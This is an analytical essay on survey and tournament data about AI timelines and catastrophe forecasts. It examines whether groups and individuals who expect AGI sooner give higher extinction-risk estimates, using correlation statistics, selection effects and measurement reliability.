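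Using the tournament's figures for deaths of over 10% of humanity, 2.13% and 12%, removes some of the mismatch because they match the panel's question. This weakens the correlation only slightly, to −0.93, but makes the slope much less steep. A group whose milestone is ten years closer now gives a risk about 2.2 times as high, compared with about 3.8 times with the extinction figures. The tournament's AI experts and the panel's experts also differ by a factor of 2.4 on this nearly identical catastrophe question. Timelines cannot explain that difference, since both groups are 24 years from their milestones.

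The year of the survey matters too. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes its questions as nearly identical to those of the 2022 wave, but the combined forecast for machines that can do every task moved from 2060 to 2047. This 13-year shift, which reflects a year of AI news and a change in who answered, is almost as large as the 14-year gap between the tournament's AI experts and its superforecasters. Someone comparing a 2022 group with a 2026 group therefore cannot tell whether their forecasts differ because of outlook or because of what each group had seen AI do.

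Changing the answer format can shift forecasts by more than the groups differ from each other. When the tournament's organisers asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100, the median was 5% if they asked for a percentage, but roughly a million times lower if they asked for odds and gave examples of very unlikely events. Experts may be less affected by the format than the public, but the tournament had also shown its participants a list of earlier estimates of AI risk, several of them exactly 5%, which could have pulled some answers towards that number.

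Two surveys that used almost the same wording allow a fairer comparison, and the group with shorter timelines was also more worried. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a group made up largely of people early in their careers in AI. Half of them expected machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than workers by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes like human extinction. Among the researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues, whose 50% year for the same milestone was 2047, between 38% and 51% put at least a 10% chance on outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the question. Epoch AI notes that the first group's outlook is common in the AI safety community, so the two groups could differ in many ways besides their timelines.

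### Newer forecasts from the expert panel

The panel allows a better test because it asks experts, superforecasters and the general public the same questions at the same time. In spring 2026, its superforecasters' median date for AGI was 2047, three years earlier than its experts' median and the reverse of the 2022 order. This difference is small compared with the experts' uncertainty. On the assumption stated in the table, the median expert gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

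In the same wave, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks of eight hours or more. Task length was based on the work of METR, a research organisation that measures the tasks AI models can complete by the time a human expert would need. The groups came in the same order, with the median superforecaster answering 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. But experts who had answered in both 2025 and 2026 expected more from AI than superforecasters did on a ten-point scale of technological importance, where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. These experts expected AI to reach an average of 8.06 by 2040, while superforecasters expected 7.89.

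If groups with shorter timelines still gave higher risk forecasts, superforecasters should now be about as worried as experts, or slightly more so. The published results don't show whether this is true for catastrophe, because the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the May and June 2026 wave gives catastrophe medians for experts but no separate ones for superforecasters or economists.

The closest substitute is a question in the same wave about smaller disasters, the probability that AI would cause an event killing at least 50 people or doing $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median was 70% for superforecasters, 62% for experts and 35% for the public. Their timelines on the METR question follow the same order, with the group that expects the fastest progress giving the highest chance of harm. Three groups would fall into the predicted order by chance one time in six,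 so the match is suggestive at best. It may also arise only because the question has a fixed end date, since faster progress leaves more time for harm before the end of 2050.

A person's forecast of an event killing 50 people is also a poor guide to their view of extinction. In the spring wave, 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, compared with 57.5% of experts and 42.0% of the public. Superforecasters had the shortest timelines and were the most confident that AI would cause a serious accident, but they were also the most optimistic about its overall effect. The public had the longest timelines, the lowest expectation of a harmful event and the least optimism about AI's overall effect. Whether shorter timelines go with more pessimism across these three groups therefore depends on whether pessimism is measured by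 expectations of a serious accident or of AI's overall effect.

Comparisons between professions provide even less support. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, which presents the panel's first results from 2025, found no systematic differences between the forecasts of economists, computer scientists, people in industry and people in policy. If economists and computer scientists have about the same timelines, a small difference in their average risk forecasts is weak evidence about how timelines and risk forecasts are related.

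Economists' forecasts were also similar to those of other groups in a larger comparison. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed academic economists, staff of AI companies, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. The median respondent in each group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 and annual US growth of 2.5%. Economists on average gave a 61.4% probability to moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030, so scepticism about the economic effects did not rest on a belief that AI would stall.

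Karger and colleagues also examined why experts disagree about the long-run economy. They found that most of the disagreement came from expecting different consequences from equally capable AI, rather than from expecting AI to improve at different speeds. This resembles the tournament's result, where differences in the forecast chance of AGI explained little of the gap in extinction risk forecasts. However, the reasons for disagreeing about growth and employment may differ from those for disagreeing about extinction.

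### Disagreement inside each group

Group medians also don't show how much the members of a group disagree. The tournament's individual answers are public, and a later reanalysis compared them on a logarithmic scale. Among the 88 superforecasters, the highest estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest, excluding answers of exactly zero. Most of the 29 AI experts gave estimates between one in a thousand and near certainty, but two gave far lower ones. The AI experts' estimates for extinction by 2030 differed by a factor of about ten billion. The 15 specialists in general existential risk had the closest agreement of any group about 2100, but their estimates still differed by a factor of 10 to 100.

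By comparison, the eightfold gap between the medians of superforecasters and AI experts is a little under one order of magnitude. Setting it against the full range exaggerates the contrast, because one extreme answer can widen a range by several orders of magnitude, and probabilities like one in a trillion are not precise estimates. The standard deviation is a fairer measure of spread. If the logarithms of the risk estimates have a standard deviation of one to two orders of magnitude within each group, which is plausible given such wide ranges, the difference between the groups accounts for 4% to 13% of the variance in log risk. This calculation uses group sizes of 88 superforecasters and 29 AI experts and treats the gap between medians as a gap between means.

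This share limits how much the difference between the two groups can contribute to the pooled correlation. The between-group term in the formula cannot exceed η_R, the square root of the share, in absolute value. η_R is 0.19 for a share of 4% and 0.36 for 13%. The term would reach that limit only if all superforecasters had the same timeline and all AI experts shared an earlier one. In a pooled sample like the tournament's, a large difference between the groups' medians would therefore produce only a weak or moderate correlation across individuals, unless timelines and risk were also correlated within the groups.

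The expert panel is similarly divided. Murphy and colleagues found that, across all questions, roughly half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between people and half from the uncertainty each person expressed. Karger and colleagues likewise found that the differences between their five groups were small compared with the disagreement within them.

The 59 AI safety leaders, who all attended a summit on existential risk and share many assumptions, gave similar timelines for AGI. Half of them put the 50% date between 2031 and 2036, and nobody put it after 2045. Their estimates of the probability of extinction or disempowerment varied widely, from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%. Leaders whose AGI dates were within a few years of each other could still disagree about whether such an outcome was more likely than not, and the correlation between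 the two answers was only −0.25.

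## Correlations among individuals inside one group

The only published correlation between timelines and catastrophe forecasts inside one group appears to be −0.25, among AI safety leaders. The other evidence is an informal check of AI researchers' answers and a survey that mixed several professions. Larger public datasets could be used to measure the correlation among AI researchers, but searches found no such analysis.

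### AI safety leaders in 2026

The 59 leaders are the summit attendees who agreed to let the organisers publish their answers. A correlation from so few people is imprecise, and a confidence interval shows by how much. The usual method converts r to z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)], which has a roughly normal distribution across samples. Here z is −0.255, with a standard error of 1/√(59 − 3), or about 0.134. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction and converting back gives a 95% interval for r of −0.48 to +0.01. The survey is therefore compatible with a fairly strong negative correlation among people like these attendees, and barely compatible with none.

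The leaders' risk estimates had a standard deviation of 24.2 percentage points. Timelines account for only about 6% of the variance, so predictions of each leader's risk estimate from their timeline would still typically be off by about 23.4 points.

A weak correlation can still go with a steep slope. The organisers did not publish the standard deviation of the AGI dates, but the middle half of the dates spanned five years, which suggests a standard deviation of about four. If so, a leader whose date is one year earlier gives a risk about 1.5 points higher on average (0.25 × 24.2/4), with a 95% interval from roughly zero to about 3 points. McAleese's guess of one point per year is well inside that range. The leaders may give timing about as much weight as he does, and the correlation may be weak because they disagree much more about the other factors that affect risk.

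With only 59 respondents, one person's answers can noticeably change the correlation. The latest AGI date was 2045. If the person who gave it also gave the lowest risk estimate, 5%, they contributed about −0.05 of the −0.25 correlation. If they had instead given the highest estimate, 95%, they would have contributed about +0.11, and the other 58 would have had to contribute −0.36 to produce the same correlation.

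The organisers also compared leaders who expected AGI by 2032 with those who expected it later. Those with earlier dates leaned towards spending more of the field's resources on preventing a takeover by misaligned AI (AI with goals its makers did not intend), while those with later dates leaned substantially towards spending less. The organisers describe this difference as more pronounced than the link between timelines and overall risk. This may be because the risk question covered every cause of extinction or disempowerment, and someone who mainly fears nuclear war or an AI-enabled dictatorship may see less connection between that risk and the date of AGI. But a spending preference isn't a risk estimate, and people with short timelines might favour work on misalignment because they think it is urgent, even if they consider a takeover no more likely than their colleagues do.

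### AI researchers in 2022 and 2023

While writing his essay on a "general factor of doom", Heninger picked three pairs of questions from the 2022 survey of AI researchers to check for correlations, and wrote that they "didn't look correlated". Only one pair included a catastrophe forecast. It compared the chance of human-level AI within ten years with the chance of human extinction because people lose control of such AI. The other two compared timelines with how fast technology or AI would advance after human-level AI arrives.

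He published no coefficients and treated the exercise as a spot check. He also thought the survey was probably irrelevant to his question about AI safety researchers. He was unsure how to interpret the result. The respondents might have thought about each question separately and in detail, or they might not have had even a crude model of the future.

The timeline–extinction comparison probably included few people, because the survey gave each respondent only some of the questions. According to Grace and colleagues, 461 of the 738 respondents in 2022 gave usable timelines for machines that can do every task, and about half of them would have answered in the format that asks for the chance within ten years. Only 162 people estimated the risk of extinction from loss of control. If the survey assigned these questions independently, about 50 people answered both. With 50 people, a true correlation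 of −0.25 would reach statistical significance only about 40% of the time and would be easy to miss by eye. Heninger's check therefore doesn't conflict with the result for safety leaders.

Grace and colleagues also divided the 2023 respondents by where they had studied as undergraduates. Those who had studied in Asia expected machines to do every task 11 years earlier than everyone else. They also gave a higher median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment, 10% against 5% for those who had studied in North America or Europe. On the broader question about extremely bad outcomes, however, the median was 5% in every region. These comparisons are between subgroups, so they are weak evidence about individual researchers.

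### A survey that mixed professions

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and compared each person's answers across questions. About 42% agreed that "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about", and Field reports that this belief was highly correlated with others in the survey. But the statement combines a timeline with a judgement about worry. A person who expects AGI in 2060 and is alarmed by that would disagree with it, as would a person who expects AGI in 2030. Because the statement partly measures worry, it would correlate somewhat with other measures of worry even if timelines did not.

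The sample also combined academics (66%), people in industry (16%) and safety researchers (9%). On a five-point scale of agreement, safety researchers averaged 1.86 for the statement that AGI is too far away and 1.57 for the statement that catastrophic risks are generally overstated. Academics averaged 3.18 and 3.27, and industry respondents 2.93 and 3.57. Even though few safety researchers took part, these differences between occupations add about 0.12 to the pooled correlation between the two statements. A within-group correlation would have to exclude this contribution.

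Field also reports a strong correlation between "timelines" and views on the seriousness of AI risk, but these timelines are preferences about when people should build AGI, not forecasts of when they will. Respondents who wanted AGI soon tended to be less worried. This does not show that people who forecast shorter timelines give lower risk estimates.

### What the public data could show

The individual answers to the AI researcher surveys and the tournament are public. The table shows the 95% interval that each dataset would give if its correlation were −0.25, the same as for the safety leaders. Where the timeline question asks for a probability of AGI, the sign of r is reversed, so that a negative r always means that forecasts of earlier AGI go with forecasts of higher risk.

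| Group and timeline question | People with both answers | 95% interval if r = −0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Tournament AI experts, date of advanced AI | at most 9 | −0.78 to +0.50 |
| Tournament superforecasters, date of advanced AI | about 33 | −0.55 to +0.10 |
| Tournament superforecasters, chance of AGI by 2070 | at most 78 | −0.45 to −0.03 |
| AI researchers 2022, Heninger's timeline–extinction pair | about 50 | −0.49 to +0.03 |
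| AI researchers 2023, machines that do every task | about 1,700 | −0.29 to −0.20 |

The tournament had too few AI experts for a useful estimate of the correlation. Its superforecasters could provide a rough one, but they discussed the questions in teams, so their answers are not fully independent and the true uncertainty is larger than a calculation assuming independence would give.

The 2023 survey of AI researchers is by far the best opportunity to measure the correlation within one group. Grace and colleagues obtained 1,714 usable timelines for machines that can do every task, and they asked every respondent the question about extremely bad outcomes. That question also avoids the arithmetic link between the two forecasts. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) discusses how to handle the timeline answers. The remaining step is to compare those answers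 with the same people's risk estimates.

### How unreliable answers weaken a correlation

Even a perfect analysis of these data would probably understate how closely people's underlying views are related. The reliability of a set of answers is the share of its variance that reflects lasting differences between people's views. The rest comes from accidents, such as a hasty guess or a misread question. If the accidents in one forecast are unrelated to those in the other and to people's real views, then:

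observed r = true r × √(reliability of timelines × reliability of risk estimates)

If the true correlation is −0.40 and both measures have a reliability of 0.6, the observed correlation will be −0.40 × 0.6 = −0.24, almost exactly the figure for safety leaders. Measurement error weakens correlations between the averages of large groups far less.

The formula can also be reversed to estimate what the correlation would be if answers were perfectly reliable. With reliabilities of 0.6, the safety leaders' −0.25 becomes −0.42. The same correction widens the interval, which now runs from −0.80 to about +0.02. Correcting for unreliable answers therefore makes the estimated correlation stronger, but it doesn't make a correlation of zero any less plausible.

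The formula can also mislead if the accidental parts of the two answers are correlated. A respondent who has just read a frightening article might give an earlier date and a higher risk than they would have given a week before. If the accidental parts have a correlation of −0.6, and both reliabilities are again 0.6, the survey's r will be −0.24 even if people's lasting views on the two questions are uncorrelated.

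Nobody appears to have published the reliability of either forecast, so 0.6 is only an illustration. Measuring reliability would require asking the same people the same questions twice, a few weeks apart, with no important AI news in between. Several signs suggest it is well below 1.

The clearest inconsistency comes from the survey that followed the 2022 tournament. The survey defined "transformative AI" as any scenario in which the world economy's output in some year exceeds the previous record by more than 15%. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that the median AI expert gave this a 15% chance by 2070. When asked whether output would ever exceed the record by that much before 2100, the median AI expert gave a 5% chance. The longer period includes the shorter one, so the second probability can't consistently be lower. Superforecasters' medians were also inconsistent,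 though by less, at 3.8% by 2070 and 3% by 2100. If the same people answered both questions, as the matching sample sizes suggest, some of them contradicted themselves within one survey.

The same survey produced the mismatch between superforecasters' probabilities for AGI by 2070 and their agreement that AGI would arrive within 50 years. Some of the mismatch may come from how people use an agree–disagree scale, but a person with a firm AGI date seems unlikely to give conflicting answers.

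AI researchers made similar errors. In 2023, 206 of the 2,752 people who answered questions about AI milestones (about one in thirteen) gave at least one set of probabilities that fell as the deadline got later. Grace and colleagues removed those answers, but other respondents were presumably confused in ways that were harder to detect. Experience can't do much to stabilise the answers either. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that experts necessarily lack a track record on AGI.

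### Wording effects

Grace and colleagues suggest several explanations for the 69-year gap between the dates for automating every task and every occupation, which seems at first to be the strongest evidence of unreliability. Respondents may have thought of physical work when asked about occupations but not when asked about tasks. For occupations, some may have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, although they were told to consider only feasibility. Respondents also had to date the automation of particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, before considering all occupations together.

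But a change in wording that moved everyone's date by 69 years would leave the correlation with risk unchanged, because r depends only on how people differ from each other. Wording weakens a correlation when people answering the same question understand it differently. The forum post *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* explains that different participants answered the questions about tasks and occupations, so comparing the two can't show how often this happens. The comparison does show that small differences in interpretation can shift dates by decades. If one researcher thinks of adoption and a colleague thinks of feasibility, their dates may be far apart even though they agree about the technology.

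The safety leaders' comments show that they also interpreted the risk question differently. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment considerably more likely. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if people's considered preferences still had a major influence on it, even with no present-day humans around. Two leaders who expect the same future could therefore report quite different risks.

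The format of the question is easier to deal with, because the analyst knows which version each respondent received. In the 2023 survey, 875 people gave a year for each probability and 837 gave a probability for each year, and the 50% date was about 17 years later in the second format. Combining the two formats without adjusting for this difference would weaken a correlation modestly, for example from −0.25 to about −0.23 if dates within each format had a standard deviation of 20 years.

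### Percentages, logarithms and ranks

Risk estimates are heavily skewed, so the correlation can depend on whether the analyst uses the percentages themselves, their logarithms or only their order.

Suppose five people expect AGI in 4, 6, 8, 10 and 30 years, and put the risk of catastrophe at 20%, 5%, 90%, 10% and 0.01% respectively. The correlation between timeline and risk is −0.33 with raw percentages, −0.50 with ranks, and −0.93 with the logarithms of the risks. The logarithm of 0.01% is far from the other four, and the person who gave that answer also has by far the longest timeline. Without that person, the three correlations are +0.18, 0 and +0.08.

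Each scale suits a different idea of how timing affects risk. McAleese's calculation adds a percentage point for each year, so raw percentages would detect that pattern best. Logarithms suit the arithmetic link because they turn its product into a sum. Ranks require only that people with shorter timelines tend to give higher risks, no matter how much higher, and no single extreme answer can dominate them.

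The choice of scale probably matters little for the safety leaders, whose estimates all lay between 5% and 95%. It could matter a lot for the superforecasters, whose estimates for extinction span many orders of magnitude. On the raw scale, nearly all their estimates would look the same, and a few people with estimates of several per cent would determine r. On the log scale, r would depend heavily on whether someone wrote one in a million or one in a billion, a distinction few people can make reliably. Zero has no logarithm, so the analyst must drop answers of zero or replace them with a small number, and the number chosen can change the result.

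Asking people to choose a range avoids some of these problems. The audience at a Harvard event described in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) did this, and the median answer before the event was 40–60%. But a range groups people who would have said 41% with people who would have said 59%, which also weakens a correlation slightly.

Timeline forecasts also include extreme answers. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich points out in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that not every AI researcher assumes someone will build a machine able to outperform people at every task. Some respondents therefore answered "never" when asked for a date. Grace and colleagues recorded this as 100 million years in 2023, which did not affect their combined forecasts. However, a few such values would dominate an ordinary correlation. A rank correlation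 avoids this problem too, because it treats "never" as the latest date.

### Asking about the wrong milestone

Even a survey that measured AGI dates perfectly could miss the date that matters to respondents. One commenter on AI Impacts' announcement of the 2023 survey argued that dates for automating every task or occupation are little help in predicting when AI could kill everyone, because AI might become able to do so before anyone sees it do every human job. Dates for full automation can also be late for reasons that have little to do with danger. Several safety leaders said they would have given earlier years if the definition of AGI had left out physical work, and one expected robots to be the limiting factor.

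AI may also become dangerous only some time after AGI arrives. Someone could expect AI to match human workers by 2030 but think that only a far more capable system, still decades away, could overpower humanity. Many AI researchers seem to allow for such a delay. In 2023, their median estimate was a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years of machines that can do every task, and a 60% chance within thirty years.

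To see how much this could matter, suppose AGI dates in a group have a standard deviation of 4 years, and the expected delay between AGI and dangerously powerful AI has a standard deviation of 8 years. Suppose also that the date of dangerously powerful AI has a correlation of −0.50 with risk estimates, and that AGI dates matter only because they help to determine it. The correlation between AGI dates and risk then depends on how AGI dates are related to the delay:

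| Correlation between AGI date and delay | Correlation between AGI date and risk |
|---|---|
| +0.5: people who expect AGI sooner expect a shorter delay | −0.38 |
| 0: the two are unrelated | −0.22 |
| −0.5: people who expect AGI sooner expect a longer delay | 0 |

The top row shows Kokotajlo's view that if AGI is easy to build, it will arrive both earlier and more abruptly. The bottom row shows the view Heninger attributes to Christiano, that a slow takeoff makes AGI arrive earlier. If most of a group held the second view, a survey could find no correlation between AGI dates and risk, even though everyone's risk estimate depended on when they expected dangerous AI.

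In one of his spot checks, Heninger compared the probabilities researchers gave for human-level AI within 20 years with those they gave for vastly smarter AI within two years after that, and saw no correlation. This fits the middle row, but the check was too informal to rule out the others. The objection also matters little for people who expect the delay to be very short, because their two dates nearly coincide. Researchers could test the objection directly by asking survey respondents for both dates and checking which one better predicts their risk estimates.

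## Causal explanations of the mismatch between the two levels

A correlation can be strong between groups but weak among colleagues for several reasons, some of which don't involve timelines influencing risk estimates. In the diagrams below, each arrow points from a cause to its effect. As before, a negative correlation means that shorter timelines go with higher risk estimates.

| Explanation | Causal diagram | Correlation between groups | Correlation inside a group |
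|---|---|---|---|
| Either belief leads people to join | timeline → membership ← risk estimate | Strongly negative | Often positive, but depends on who joins |
| Membership narrows the range of timelines | membership ← timeline → risk estimate | Strongly negative | Negative but weakened |
| Groups differ in training or social circle | timeline ← background → risk estimate | Strongly negative | Near zero |
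| Some people generally expect disaster | timeline ← temperament → risk estimate | Negative if temperament differs between groups | Negative |
| Worry shortens timelines | risk estimate → timeline | Negative | Negative |
| Groups have norms for both beliefs | timeline ← membership → risk estimate | Strongly negative | Near zero, with little spread |

Several of these processes could be operating at once.

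### Joining because of a belief

Suppose there are 400 people, with 100 holding each combination of a short or long timeline and a high or low risk estimate. The two beliefs are unrelated, because half the people with short timelines give high risk estimates and so do half the people with long ones. Now everyone with a short timeline or a high risk estimate joins the AI safety field:

| | High risk estimate | Low risk estimate |
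|---|---|---|
| Short timeline | 100 join | 100 join |
| Long timeline | 100 join | 100 stay out |

Two-thirds of the 300 members have short timelines, and two-thirds give high risk estimates. No non-members have short timelines or give high risk estimates. Anyone comparing the two groups would see a perfect correlation between the beliefs.

Among the members, the link is reversed. All 100 members with long timelines give high risk estimates, compared with half of the 200 with short timelines. One-third of all members have a short timeline and give a high risk estimate, whereas 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 would if the two were unrelated. The covariance is therefore 1/3 − 4/9 = −1/9, and dividing it by the variance of each belief, 2/9, gives a correlation of −0.5. If timelines are counted in years, the correlation is r = +0.5, because short timelines then have the lower values.

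The correlation among members in this example arises because those with long timelines must have joined for the only other available reason, a high risk estimate. Neither belief influences the other, and nobody changed their mind. Statisticians call this collider bias because two arrows in the diagram collide at "membership".

The joining rule is too simple, though. Someone who expects AGI soon but thinks it will be harmless has little reason to work on AI safety, and might prefer a job at an AI company. Someone who thinks AGI will be dangerous but is 80 years away may find other problems more pressing. People who expect AGI soon and think it will be dangerous may be the most likely to join. The next table applies four joining rules to the same kind of population, in which half the people have short timelines and half give high risk estimates.

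| Chance of joining with neither belief, one, or both | Members with short timelines | Non-members with short timelines | r among members if the beliefs are unrelated in the population | Population r needed to give −0.25 among members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0%, 100%, 100% | 67% | 0% | +0.50 | Impossible |
| 10%, 50%, 90% | 70% | 30% | +0.19 | −0.53 |
| 4%, 20%, 100% | 83% | 31% | 0 | −0.42 |
| 10%, 20%, 90% | 79% | 35% | −0.15 | −0.13 |

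All four rules make members look both more worried and more convinced that AGI is near, but they affect the correlation among members very differently. Under the first rule, r among members can never be negative, whatever the correlation in the population, which is hard to reconcile with the −0.25 found among safety leaders. The other three can all produce −0.25, from population correlations as different as −0.13 and −0.53. Without knowing who joins and why, one can't tell whether the leaders' correlation overstates or understates the link among people in general.

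### Evidence that beliefs affect who takes part

The organisers of the safety leaders' survey described the respondents as self-selected and probably skewed towards people who had already concluded that existential risks deserve attention. When they published the results, one reader objected that the summit had invited people partly because they shared a particular cluster of views. An organiser accepted that this was fair for an event about existential risk. Another reader said the same applies to timelines, because people who think AGI is far away are less likely to become AI safety leaders, and those who worry mainly about present-day harms often call themselves AI ethicists and would be unlikely to attend. If both readers are right, beliefs about existential risk and beliefs about timelines both affect who takes part.

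Selection also affected the 2022 tournament, whose experts were much more likely than its superforecasters to have attended an effective altruism meetup. In *#200*, a podcast interview (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, said the organisers recruited experts by contacting people at academic labs, companies and think tanks, and by asking their own professional contacts to pass the invitation on. About 500 people applied. Karger called the result "in many ways a convenience sample" of people willing to spend four months on forecasts.

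A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* suggested that the experts who took part were unusually open to unorthodox ideas, which made them both more willing to participate and more receptive to arguments that AI could kill everyone. Long forecasting tournaments are normal for superforecasters but strange for busy specialists, and 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. These dropout rates are consistent with the reader's explanation, but they don't show whether the people who left were more or less worried than those who stayed. The reader proposed giving participants personality tests and recruiting academics in unrelated fields as a comparison group.

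The organisers of the 2023 project that paired people concerned about AI risk with sceptics deliberately recruited two groups that disagreed strongly, so the size of the gap in risk estimates mostly reflects how they recruited. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and members of the wider effective altruism community referred the concerned participants.

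None of this shows that the beliefs came before the membership. A person might go to an effective altruism meetup because they already fear AI, or start to fear it because of what they hear there, and attendance figures would look the same either way.

### A narrow range of timelines

Selection can also hide a real influence of timelines on risk estimates. If people join the safety field only when they expect AGI soon, its members will have similar timelines, but they may disagree as much as anyone else about how hard alignment is or how governments will react. Timelines then account for a smaller share of the variation in risk estimates among members than in the whole population.

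Let r be the correlation in the population, and let u be the spread of timelines inside the group divided by their spread in the population, with both measured as standard deviations. The correlation inside the group is then:

r′ = ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²)

If r is −0.5 and u is 0.4, the numerator is −0.2 and the denominator is √(0.75 + 0.04), or about 0.89. The correlation within the group is therefore about −0.23, which is less than half as strong as in the population and close to the result for safety leaders.

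The textbook chapter *Direct Selection* illustrates the effect with 668 people who took two American college admissions tests, the SAT and the ACT. Their scores on the two tests had a correlation of 0.66. Among people who scored above 1200 on the SAT, the correlation was 0.43. The spread of SAT scores in this subgroup was 0.51 times the original, for which the formula predicts a correlation of 0.41, close to the observed value. Among those who also had a high ACT score, the correlation was 0.25.

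Psychologists often estimate the correlation among all applicants from the correlation among those admitted. R Documentation's *rangeCorrection* gives the formula, known as Thorndike Case 2, which uses u, the selected group's standard deviation divided by the population's. With a u of 0.4, the safety leaders' correlation of −0.25 becomes −0.54, with a 95% interval of −0.80 to +0.02. The estimate depends heavily on the choice of population. The leaders' AGI dates have a standard deviation of about four years, so u is 0.4 if the population's standard deviation is ten years and 0.2 if it is twenty. With a u of 0.2, the estimate would be −0.79.

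According to *Restriction of Range Corrections When Both Distribution and Selection Assumptions Are Violated* by Gross and Fleischman, the correction is accurate when the relation is a straight line with equal scatter along its length and selection depends only on the first variable, which here is the timeline. Both conditions are doubtful in this case. People probably join the safety field partly because of their risk estimates, and a straight line can't fit the whole population if risk is measured in percentages. The leaders' average risk estimate was 34%, and it fell by about 1.5 points for each year later that a leader expected AGI. The tournament's superforecasters expected their milestone in 38 years, about 30 years later than the average leader expected AGI, so the same slope would give them a risk of about −10%.

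Comparing slopes is a better test than comparing correlations, because selection on timelines alone weakens the correlation but leaves the slope unchanged. The AI researchers surveyed in 2023 expected their milestone in 24 years, 16 years later than the average safety leader, and gave an average risk of about 15%. Between the two groups, risk therefore falls by about 1.2 percentage points for each additional year, close to the 1.5 points found among the leaders. This is weak evidence, since the leaders' slope is very uncertain and the two surveys defined their milestones and bad outcomes differently. Still, it's possible that a year's difference in timelines goes with about the same difference in risk between groups and within them, and that only the scatter around the line differs.

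Whether risk estimates also have a narrow range among safety leaders depends on the scale. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, analysed 163 forecasts of AI-caused extinction from tournament participants of all kinds. With answers of exactly zero excluded and his annual figures converted to cover the whole period up to 2100, the 5th percentile was about one in a million and the 95th percentile about 37%. The safety leaders' answers to their broader question ran from 5% to 95%. The leaders therefore disagreed more than the tournament participants in percentage points but far less in ratios.

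Recruitment can widen a range as well as narrow it. *Direct Selection* shows that sampling only people from the two ends of a distribution makes a correlation stronger. The 2023 project did something similar by choosing people with opposite views on risk. If timelines and risk estimates are related in the population, pooling all 22 participants would make the relationship look stronger than it is.

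### Backgrounds that shape both beliefs

A third factor, such as professional training, friends or reading, could influence both beliefs without either influencing the other. If everyone in a group has the same background, it can explain why the group's average differs from another group's, but not why its members differ from each other. This would produce a strong between-group correlation and none within the groups.

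Rosenberg and colleagues report that the two sides in the 2023 project had different assumptions about how the world works. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly, which made the rapid extinction of humanity seem unlikely. The concerned participants started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, as when large mammals disappeared after humans reached new continents. They also gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments. The sceptics doubted that such arguments were very useful for forecasting and wanted to see real demonstrations of dangerous abilities.

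Either difference could affect timelines and risk together. Someone who thinks the world changes slowly will tend to expect a longer wait before AI surpasses humans and more warning before anything goes badly wrong. Trust in multi-step arguments could also affect both forecasts, because the cases for AGI within a decade and for AI takeover both rely on events nobody has seen. However, the two sides gave almost the same probability of powerful AI by 2100. Their assumptions about change seem to have affected their forecasts of AI displacing humans much more than their forecasts of AI matching humans.

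### A general factor of doom

Temperament is a different kind of shared cause because it varies among colleagues. Heninger got the idea of a "general factor of doom" from a survey of climate experts. Experts who expected severe damage from climate change and had little confidence in current efforts were more opposed to geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet), although he had expected them to be more open to it. He guessed that people first decide how bad the whole situation is and then answer each question to match.

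To test this, he proposed asking climate experts seemingly unrelated questions about possible harms, such as how much one degree of warming would weaken the Asian monsoon and how much carbon dioxide the United States will emit in 2040. If the answers were correlated, a general factor would be the likely cause. For AI, he listed nine questions, including when AGI will arrive, how fragile good values are, and how hard it is to enforce rules on AI research. He had the impression that many people's answers were correlated, though he said he had no good evidence. He compared the pattern to the halo effect, in which one good quality leads people to assume others.

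A general factor does not have to be strong to explain the correlation among safety leaders. If it is the only connection between two forecasts, their correlation is the product of each forecast's correlation with the factor. Suppose pessimism has a correlation of −0.5 with years until AGI and +0.5 with risk estimates, so that it accounts for only a quarter of the variance in each. The two forecasts will then have a correlation of −0.25, even though changing a person's timeline would not change their risk estimate.

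Heninger's critics replied that correlated answers can come from sound reasoning. The commenter leogao wrote that their answers to most of the nine questions were correlated because they followed from one underlying model of AI. They argued that a community that is good at finding the truth should come to agree on most questions, with only a few real disputes. Korzekwa thought that a single model could explain some pessimistic beliefs but not others, such as near-certainty that someone will fund AGI despite serious efforts to stop it, or the view that narrow AI has no strategic importance. Kokotajlo agreed that such beliefs should be only mildly correlated with timelines, and suggested measuring the correlations to see how biased people are.

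Another commenter, Ape in the coat, suggested instead that experts in the climate survey who want emissions cuts play down the promise of geoengineering because they see it as a rival solution. Similarly, AI safety researchers who hope to solve alignment technically may be pessimistic about regulation. The climate survey also gives some reason to doubt that a single factor explains the answers. Respondents who expected severe damage in their own country were more favourable to geoengineering, but a general sense of doom should have made them less favourable.

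### People who worry about several hazards

The tournament partly tests the general factor, because it asked the same people about unrelated dangers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, participants who gave higher estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give higher estimates for biological threats and nuclear weapons. A belief about AI timelines can't easily explain the higher estimates for nuclear weapons.

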